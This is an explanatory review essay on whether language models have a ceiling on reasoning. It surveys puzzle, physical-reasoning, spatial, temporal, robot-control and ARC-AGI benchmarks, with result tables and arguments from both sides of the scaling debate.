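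Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. On the eight-disk version, which takes 255 moves, models usually made their first mistake before move 50. With ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it failed before move 50. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

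Models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The models then began to write less, although they were mostly far below the limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The drop was largest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that extra computation per answer can help only up to a limit.

They also put a complete solution procedure in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping. The models only had to carry it out, but they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is the most surprising of the results, because finding a solution should be harder than executing one. It suggests that execution was the weak point in the earlier tests too.

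In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus concluded more broadly that even the newest reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data. This repeats his earlier argument about the training space, and the river crossing results give it some support. A river crossing with three pairs takes far fewer moves than a Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web. If so, familiarity would explain the results better than solution length does.

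### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, came within days. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he intended the paper as satire, but its objections still deserve an answer.

One of the criticisms was clearly right. The Apple researchers had counted the models' failures on river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three. They have since limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, a size that can be solved.

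Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write the answer, or stopped early so that they wouldn't. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen's first draft overestimated how much text the puzzle needs. At his corrected figure of ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token limit, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. He conceded that most models failed well before the limit, and suggested that they misjudged how much they could write.

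The evidence mostly goes against the explanation that models fail because they reach the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves long before the end of the list, whereas stopping early would only leave the list unfinished. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer was cut off, and concludes that the token limit was not the main cause of failure.

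In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it didn't need to give long answers. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

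Their river crossings, all of which had solutions, gave very different results. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across. One pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, so the plan takes 197 crossings but needs only one idea. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle takes.

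In his last experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He ran only a few trials, but nearly all the programs were correct. The result shows that the models could write the procedure as code, but they may have reproduced it from their training data, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that using a tool well does not require understanding the problem.

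### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The probability that it gets all T moves right is then pᵀ. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
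| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A defender of scaling can point to the ten-disk row, which shows how slow progress on single steps can produce rapid progress on long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly change an ordinary benchmark score, but it raises the chance of a full solution from 36% to 90%. In general, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

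A critic can point to the 15-disk row, since any fixed error rate above zero leads to failure once a puzzle is long enough. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model solve puzzles with only three or four more disks. If scaling never brings the error rate to zero, some puzzles will always be too long for the model to finish.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy dropped sharply on the harder versions, often by more than 50%. The researchers had proposed beforehand that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually, while pattern matching should break down abruptly. But in the table's 99% column, success falls from 73% to 8% when the puzzle grows by three disks,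 even though the model is just as reliable on every move. Utsho and colleagues use the formula behind the table to explain why the Tower of Hanoi is hard. Since that formula predicts an abrupt collapse, the collapse cannot show whether a model is reasoning or matching familiar patterns.

Still, independent errors cannot fully explain the failures, because they would not make a model fail earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Raju and Netrapalli also found that the formula fits poorly for tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing lists. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention build up when a model processes many similar symbols, and that it writes a wrong symbol once the total crosses a threshold.

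Their own formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other counts the directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, the accuracy at length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If a model is 99% accurate at length 100, this formula gives 68% at length 200 and 25% at length 400. If errors were independent, accuracy would be 98% and 96%. So accuracy stays high for a while and then drops steeply, even though the model's method doesn't change.

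The formula fitted most results well across eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case. The tasks included chains of many multiplications and additions, each using the previous result. A good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove the mechanism, but Raju and Netrapalli also used their account to design prompts that reduced errors. Their work shows that a steep fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that reasoning has broken down.

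### Checking the work

Both readings of the table assume that nobody corrects mistakes. People check long calculations, and models can too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used fairly small models that did not write long chains of thought.

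Their system gives every move to a fresh copy of the model, which sees only what it needs for that move. Several copies answer the same question, and the system accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It also discards badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong has often got the move wrong too. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the accepted move is right with probability

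pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that gets 99% of moves right almost never finishes the ten-disk puzzle on its own. With a required lead of two votes, it succeeds about 90% of the time, as often as a model that gets 99.99% of moves right, and needs only about two votes per move. For 20 disks, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four gives 99%. As the required lead grows, the number of votes per move rises slowly while the chance of an error falls exponentially.

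The method works only if the votes are independent and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If all the copies share a misconception, voting will confirm it. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the puzzle into single moves themselves, and they describe finding such divisions automatically as an open problem. Their result shows that errors need not accumulate in a long procedure, but it does not show that a model can devise the procedure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split up the puzzle, but without voting, and their model still failed at about eight disks.

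Running code is another way to avoid slips. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), using randomly generated puzzles that no training text could contain. Each puzzle hides a rule of many terms, and each term checks three of twelve yes-or-no inputs. An example's label is 1 if an odd number of its active terms are satisfied, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and must find the next term out of 220 possibilities. It first has to cancel the effect of all the known terms on each example.

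The table shows correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

About half the known terms are active in each example, so with 127 known terms the model has to make roughly 2,000 small checks. Even at 99.9% accuracy per check, it would make no errors only 13% of the time. The failures without code therefore resemble the Tower of Hanoi results.

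In a follow-up experiment, Koplow and colleagues tested whether models that know a method can also carry it out. They let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then gave them the next step without letting them run programs. Although the models could still see the program that had just worked and could revise their answers three times, they got less than 1% right.

Models that got 97% of the answers wrong when working without code wrote programs that got nearly all of them right. This is an answer to the question Shojaee and colleagues raised about how a model that cannot reliably follow steps could be expected to write complex code. It also shows that these models were good at one way of combining familiar parts, which is writing a program for an unfamiliar puzzle.

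Marcus could fairly say the result supports his view too, since he had proposed combining deep learning with symbolic systems, and a programming language is a symbolic system. But the model wrote the program itself, using a skill it had learned from data, and nobody built the solution into the machine. If M in the argument for a ceiling means a network working alone, these experiments are evidence of a practical limit on exact work, though people without pencil and paper would reach their own limit much sooner. If M includes tools, the limit largely disappears on problems of this kind.

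Errors still add up in tasks where a model cannot easily check each step. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports on long tasks that models carry out by typing commands to a computer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed each segment of a task with an average probability of 0.88, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with 0.74. Over six segments, these probabilities compound to success rates of 47% and 16%. The averages are geometric, so they match the overall success rates by construction, and the match is not evidence that the errors are independent. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were not completed by any model.

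*ExeWorldBench* (2026) shows a similar decline when models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each mechanical event has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The decline was much smaller when the same model worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming harness (the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions). Since the model was the same in both cases, much of the decline cannot be due to a fixed limit in the network.

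## How well do models handle objects, space and time?

The tests described so far used words, symbols and code. The argument for a ceiling also concerns what children learn by looking and touching, such as that a ball cannot pass through a wall. Researchers mostly test this knowledge with pictures and video, which makes wrong answers harder to interpret. A model may misread the picture, draw the wrong conclusion after reading it correctly, or get both steps right on most attempts but not all. Only wrong conclusions drawn from a correct reading directly support premise 2, the claim that current systems lack the reasoning.

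### Impossible events

Babies cannot say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at possible and impossible events, a method called violation of expectation. A baby who looks longer at a ball passing through a wall than at one bouncing off it was probably surprised. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how researchers adapted the method for machines. A video model predicts what comes next, and the gap between its prediction and the actual video serves as a measure of surprise. If the model has learned how objects behave, the gap should be larger for impossible videos than for possible ones.

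*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 1,416 realistic videos made with video-game software. The videos test four principles: objects still exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. The videos show both courses with and without the brick, so each course is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model therefore cannot succeed by learning that a particular movement looks odd.

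People judged 96% of the videos correctly, based on the majority view of three viewers, where chance is 50%. Among chatbots that accept video, which had to say whether the events were plausible, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 56%. The best predictive model, V-JEPA 2, got 58%. The model scores are each model's best result from several runs, which inflates them, but the chatbots also received only a limited number of frames from each video, which may have lowered theirs.

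These models are more than a year old. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports newer results for networks that generate or encode video. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal states to tell possible from impossible videos were still only about 55% to 68% accurate on IntPhys 2.

High scores on such tests can also mislead. V-JEPA 2 scored 87% on the original IntPhys, which had simpler scenes. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that benchmark without a rendering flaw that offered a shortcut to the answers. The best models they tried on the new version, including V-JEPA 2, scored only about 71%.

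Another test, *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025), uses videos of real situations, with questions about what will happen next, what would have happened otherwise, and how to reach a goal. People got 85% right, and the best model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 62%.

Harder tests involve properties that nobody can see directly, such as friction. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on Physion++, where a viewer has to infer such a property from how an object moves and then predict whether it will touch another object. In each pair of trials, the objects are in the same positions when the prediction begins, but the outcomes differ because the hidden property differs. GPT-5.5 got both trials right in about 22% of pairs, compared with about 23% for random guessing. The PhysMind system, which turns the video into a runnable simulation, got both right in only 27%.

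Models do better on some physical tasks than on others, and their weak areas differ from model to model. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning published in November, OpenAI's Sol scored between 62.5% and 80% in four areas of physics but only 57.5% in electromagnetism. Weaker models often did relatively well in electromagnetism, so their results would not have predicted Sol's trouble there. If all models lacked the same ability, their strengths and weaknesses would probably be more alike.

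### Videos that break the laws of physics

Video generation is another test, since a system that understands how a ball falls should be able to show it falling. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed from three angles. A generator receives the beginning of a scene, usually with a short description, and must produce the next five seconds. A program then compares the generated video with the real one, checking where, when and how much things move, and how closely the images match.

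Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice and defined a score of 100 as the similarity between the two takes. The best video generator in the original study scored below 30, and the most realistic-looking videos were not the most physically accurate.

Flaws in the test caused some of the low scores. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movements unrelated to the experiment in 59. In one case, a rubber duck sits on a table, and the correct continuation is that nothing happens. The video generator Wan 2.2 made a hand reach into the picture and touch the duck. This breaks no law of physics, and the original description did not rule it out.

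The researchers rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movements from the scoring and tested six generators again. Most scores rose, but Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Because these changes altered the rankings so much, the benchmark is a poor basis for precise claims about what generators understand.

Producing an accurate video of an event is also harder than predicting what will happen. Most people could predict how a row of dominoes falls, but few could draw it frame by frame with the right timing. An inaccurate video therefore shows that a generator can't be trusted as a simulator for training robots, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasons poorly.

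### Layout, distance and viewpoint

The best-known test of spatial reasoning is VSI-Bench, which Jihan Yang and colleagues introduced in *Thinking in Space* in December 2024. It has more than 5,000 questions about videos filmed while walking through rooms. A typical question names three objects and asks whether the third would be to the left or right of someone standing at the first and facing the second. Answering means combining views from different moments into one layout and imagining that layout from a new position. People scored about 79% on a sample of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored less than 50%. People were far ahead on questions about layout, but their lead was much smaller on estimating sizes and distances.

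The questions in MMSI-Bench, a 2025 successor, require combining information from several photographs. People scored 97% and OpenAI's o3 scored about 40%. Another group found that models could answer many VSI-Bench questions without the video, because ordinary rooms and furniture have predictable sizes. The group released a version without the most guessable questions.

The leading models of late 2026 do much better on easy visual and spatial questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. Most questions include a picture, and one asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them (the right answer is four).

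The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People scored 91%, usually in about a minute, though they saw only one question from each group and could not use calculators or other tools. The researchers dropped any group if fewer than three in four people solved its first question, which raises the human score. They also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which makes the exam harder for models than everyday questions would be.

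Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four variants in a group correctly on four attempts each. The five best models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92%. Nobody tested people this way. If a person got 91% of questions right and their errors were independent, they would have about a 68% chance of answering all four variants correctly on one attempt each.

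The next table gives the strict score by type of question for three leading models.

| Type of question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Reasoning and language | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Space and position | 90% | 73% | 74% |
| Vision | 90% | 70% | 62% |

Gemini and Claude did worst on vision, and Gemini also did much worse on space than on reasoning and language. GPT-6.2 Astra had no such weakness, so it is hard to argue that language models in general cannot handle simple spatial questions. The exam is less informative about causes and physics because it has only two groups of questions on cause and effect and four on everyday physics.

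### Dates, durations and order

Marcus and Davis's question about George Washington's computer required comparing two dates. In 2024, Bahare Fatemi and colleagues at Google published *Test of Time*, a more careful test of reasoning about time. To keep models from relying on remembered history, they generated facts about invented people and roles. They might tell a model that E12 held role R3 from 1983 to 1987 and E40 held it from 1987 to 1990, then ask who held it just before E40. In a second part of the test, they used ordinary calculations with dates, schedules and time zones.

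The models' accuracy on the invented facts depended on details that should not matter, including the order of the facts in the prompt. Durations were especially hard to calculate. These results predate reasoning models. Counting the days between two dates takes a series of small steps, so it should be easier for models that can write out their steps or run code.

In mid-2026, Kelly and colleagues also wrote date and calendar questions for their exam, and found some that at least one current model got wrong. None of these questions passed the later checks on human accuracy and clear wording, so the finished exam does not test calendar arithmetic.

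Reading a clock in a picture is harder for models than calculating with the time it shows. ClockBench, which Alek Safar released in September 2025, consists of pictures of analogue clocks. People read 89% of them correctly, while the best model read 13%. When a model read a clock correctly, it could usually add hours to the time or convert it to another time zone.

The newest evidence on order and timing comes from IntPhys-X, a benchmark by Villar-Corrales and colleagues that combines sight and sound. For example, a model hears a drum and has to pick the video with the same number of strikes. In the hardest task, 3-Cups, a ball is under one of three cups. The model first sees examples that link each sound to a movement of the cups, then hears a series of sounds and has to choose the picture that shows where the ball ends up. Each question has two options, so chance is 50%.

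| Task | People | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Match the number of events | 99% | 56% |
| Match the timing of events | 95% | 55% |
| Match a series of lights to a series of sounds | 90% | 66% |
| Find characters' final positions, where only the number of moves matters | 85% | 61% |
| 3-Cups, where the order of moves matters | 84% | 51% |

On the computer-generated clips in the first two rows, a small network trained on video with sound scored 74% and 84%, much better than Gemini. Gemini may score lower partly because it misses the events. Some of the tested models receive only 1.6 to 5 frames per second, and when people watched the clips at 2 frames per second, their score on timing fell from 95% to 72%.

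The failure in the last row may not mean that the model can't keep track of objects over time, because the task also requires it to recognise unfamiliar sounds and learn which movement each one stands for before it can follow the cups. Gemini often failed the easier task with lights, which only requires linking sounds to events, so it may never have had the right list of moves to follow. Giving it the moves in writing would test whether it can follow the cups.

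### Controlling a robot

A model that can answer questions about a room may still be unable to do anything in it. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, in which it could write notes and programs. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, using only those notes and programs for help.

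GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking into a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every episode of three other tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor belt. In the remaining six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

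All the models failed at loading the dishwasher and the washing machine. They got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry into the drum. Yet the washing-machine task requires almost no planning, since the robot only has to move clothes from a chair into the machine. The same models could work out a checkmate or a sum and then carry it out with the robot. The difficulty seems to be in gripping soft or awkward objects, which few people would call a failure of reasoning. A fair human comparison would be a person operating the same three-fingered robot by writing code.

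A model's success with a robot also depends heavily on how it controls the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

Results with physical robots are similar. In *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports tests by the company XDOF, which had a two-armed robot repeat each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Some of the other tasks depend directly on understanding objects and space, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach or tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl.

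By late November, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This ranking suggests that training on text can teach a model something useful about physical action. But most of the index's tasks on real robots were still unsolved, and models remain far less competent than a child at physical chores such as handling laundry.

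### Slips and stable errors

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail simple tasks for lack of ability. They point out that the best models solve almost every group of questions at least once. But their measure of ability is very lenient. They count a group as solved if a model gives one correct answer in 16 attempts, spread over four questions. A model could fail one of the four every time and still count as able to answer all of them.

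Their own figures suggest that this happens. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times. If its errors were random, these numbers would be much further apart, so it must get about 2% of the questions, or 11 of the 544, wrong almost every time. Averaged over all 18 models, only about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from answers that varied between attempts.

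Different models also tend to fail the same variants. In one group of spatial questions, the 18 models got one question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and 15 of them failed it at least once. They made only 11 errors in total on the other three questions in the group, which had the same logic. The models have the general skill that the group tests, so something about that one question's picture or wording causes the errors.

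### Is the problem in the seeing?

Kelly and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, identify the cause of each wrong answer. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases, but people made only spot checks. The largest single cause, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture. Marcus could reasonably object that following a path through a picture is spatial reasoning, and that calling it perception assumes these errors aren't failures of reasoning.

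Varying how much a model reasons gives a more independent check. A longer chain of thought should help when a model reads the picture correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, but it will help much less when the model has misread the picture. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with a little reasoning and with a lot, and this table shows the strict scores.

| Type of question | GPT-6.2 Astra, little reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra, much reasoning | Gemini 4 Carbon, little reasoning | Gemini 4 Carbon, much reasoning |
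|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 57% | 98% | 55% | 98% |
| Space and position | 72% | 90% | 68% | 73% |
| Vision | 84% | 90% | 67% | 70% |

Reasoning helped models a great deal with mathematics but very little with vision. Across all 18 models, it raised scores by an average of 30 points on logical deduction and 2 points on counting objects. Scores on the main type of spatial question rose by an average of 13 points, so some spatial errors probably involve reasoning.

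People had the opposite profile, doing best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Poor visual perception would explain much of this difference, while a general weakness in reasoning about the world would be an odd explanation for it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests 21 basic visual abilities, found further signs of poor perception. On 62% of the counting questions, all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts. Even with GPT-6 Astra included, the best score for reading text in pictures was 45%.

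### Replacing the picture with words

The most direct way to tell whether a model's mistakes come from seeing or reasoning is to replace the picture with a written description of the scene. If the model fails with the picture but succeeds with the description, it had trouble seeing. If it fails with both, even though the description contains everything needed, the problem is in its reasoning.

The description must not give away the answer. For the scene with the silver ball, it could list the brick's position and the ball's position at each moment, so that the model has to notice that the two overlap. If the description said that the ball rolls through the brick, the model would not have to work that out.

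*Physics Context Builders* (2025) took this approach, with small models trained to write detailed descriptions of physical scenes for a larger model to use as extra information. On questions about colliding objects and unstable towers, the descriptions raised average accuracy by up to 13.8%. The larger model's reasoning had not changed, so the model must have been missing facts that were visible in the pictures. However, the small models had learned from simulations, so their descriptions may have included some of the physics.

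Yang and colleagues did something similar with VSI-Bench, having Gemini 1.5 Pro draw a simple map of the room on a grid before it answered questions about which object was closer to another. This raised its accuracy from 46% to 56%, and supplying a correct map raised it to 66%. So vision was part of the problem, but the model still got about a third of the answers wrong with a correct map. In their analysis of its mistakes, they attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning, nearly the reverse of what Kelly and colleagues found two years later with models that were harder to fool. The two tests have different questions, but the comparison fits the view that reasoning has improved faster than vision.

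Researchers can also keep the video and make the objects in it easier to find. Models might have been losing track of which two objects a question was about, so PhysMind coloured both objects throughout the video. Gemini 3 Flash improved a little overall, and by 28 points on pairs of trials in one kind of scene. Three other models hardly changed. Finding the objects was evidently not the main difficulty for those three models, though they may still have misjudged how the objects moved.

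### Answers from memory

Some models see enough to answer a question but rely instead on what is usually true. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out numbers, such as an object's speed, from a video and one given measurement. The models relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the video and the measurement. Such a model will give a plausible speed for a car even if the car in the video is moving at a different speed.

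Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemini 4 Argon matched sounds to materials 79% of the time on real recordings, but only 59% of the time on generated pairs of clips that differed only in the material. They suspect that it recognised the objects in the real recordings and relied on how those objects usually sound. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 8% of wrong answers had a related cause. One example was giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which one detail had changed.

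These failures are closer to what the critics have in mind, because the model has the evidence but does not reason from it. The clearest cases use only text. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. In one, a quantity fades by a fixed proportion every second, at the same rate in every area of physics. The models had to find this rule from examples and use it to calculate what would happen in new situations.

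Three models had five attempts each, and none of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Claude found the rule in four of its five attempts but always failed by the third stage. The models never got the direction of a change wrong. Typically, a model stated the new law correctly but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics, which gave different rates in different situations.

Poor vision cannot explain this failure, and neither does simple ignorance, since the models had just stated the law they failed to apply. However, there were only fifteen attempts, and the pass mark was strict. Many physics students would probably also fall back on familiar formulas. Environments where models can try things and see the results are a better test of whether they can work with unfamiliar rules more generally.

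## Can a model work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

The most demanding test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the objects are, what each button does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In September, one model scored 99.9%. Both believers in scaling and their best-known critic could take that result as support for their own views.

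### Puzzles that resist memorising

François Chollet designed the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than skill itself, which developers can increase with more training data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old solutions doesn't help. The puzzles require only a basic grasp of things such as objects and geometry, which is close to what Marcus and Davis wanted in 2019 to build into machines.

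People solve such a puzzle in about 30 seconds, but language models made almost no progress for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the new test, states that models that don't reason this way still did badly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. This supports premise 3 if the method it refers to is text prediction alone.

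ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, that the model scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

By then, the puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids written as numbers, in a prompt that never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

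### How the games work

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Each game has several levels, of which the first is easy and later ones combine rules the player should have learned by then.

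The games test causal and relational reasoning together, because every move is an intervention in Pearl's sense and most of the rules are about how objects relate to each other.

Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones, which limits what a developer can gain by training on the public set.

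The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h moves and a model takes a moves, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the last level of a six-level game counts six times as much as the first. A model that cleared only the first level, at the human pace, would score 1/21, or about 5%, for the game.

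The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it if at least two finished every level, so its description of the games as 100% solvable by people doesn't mean that everyone can solve them. The human standard for a level is roughly the median among only those who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

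### True effects, false theories

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. A model could get 0.43% by clearing only the first level, at the human pace, in one out of every eleven six-level games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' explanations of their moves to find out why the scores were so low. Coding agents compared each replay with a written solution, and people checked the agents' findings.

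The game code-named cd82 shows the most common failure. It has a container, some paint and a small target picture at the top left. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The container's direction determines which side gets painted, so the player should turn it to match the target before dipping it.

By its fourth move, Opus knew that the first key turned the container, and by its sixth, it had seen the second key apply the paint. These were the two causal facts it needed, but it never connected them with the target picture to form a plan, and it scored 0%. The foundation calls this failure "true local effect, false world model". It fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent can be perfect at reaching the next state without having a model of its world.

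GPT-5.5 also failed at cd82, but for a different reason. It mistook the game for a falling-sand simulation or for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. Both models kept mistaking the games for ones from their training data, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

The third type of failure was winning a level without learning how the game works. In ka59, the player controls two characters and must get them to two targets. Opus finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character, because the layout happened to be one where this mistake didn't prevent a win. On the second level, where the player has to match shapes and push them, Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

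Opus tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 tended not to settle on one. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but then suggested the game might be Frogger or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's explanations come from a separate run in which the foundation prompted it to describe its reasoning, because the scored run showed none.

### The shorthand of GPT-6 Astra

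The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that it uses for models it can reach only over the internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation ran the model with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

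| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
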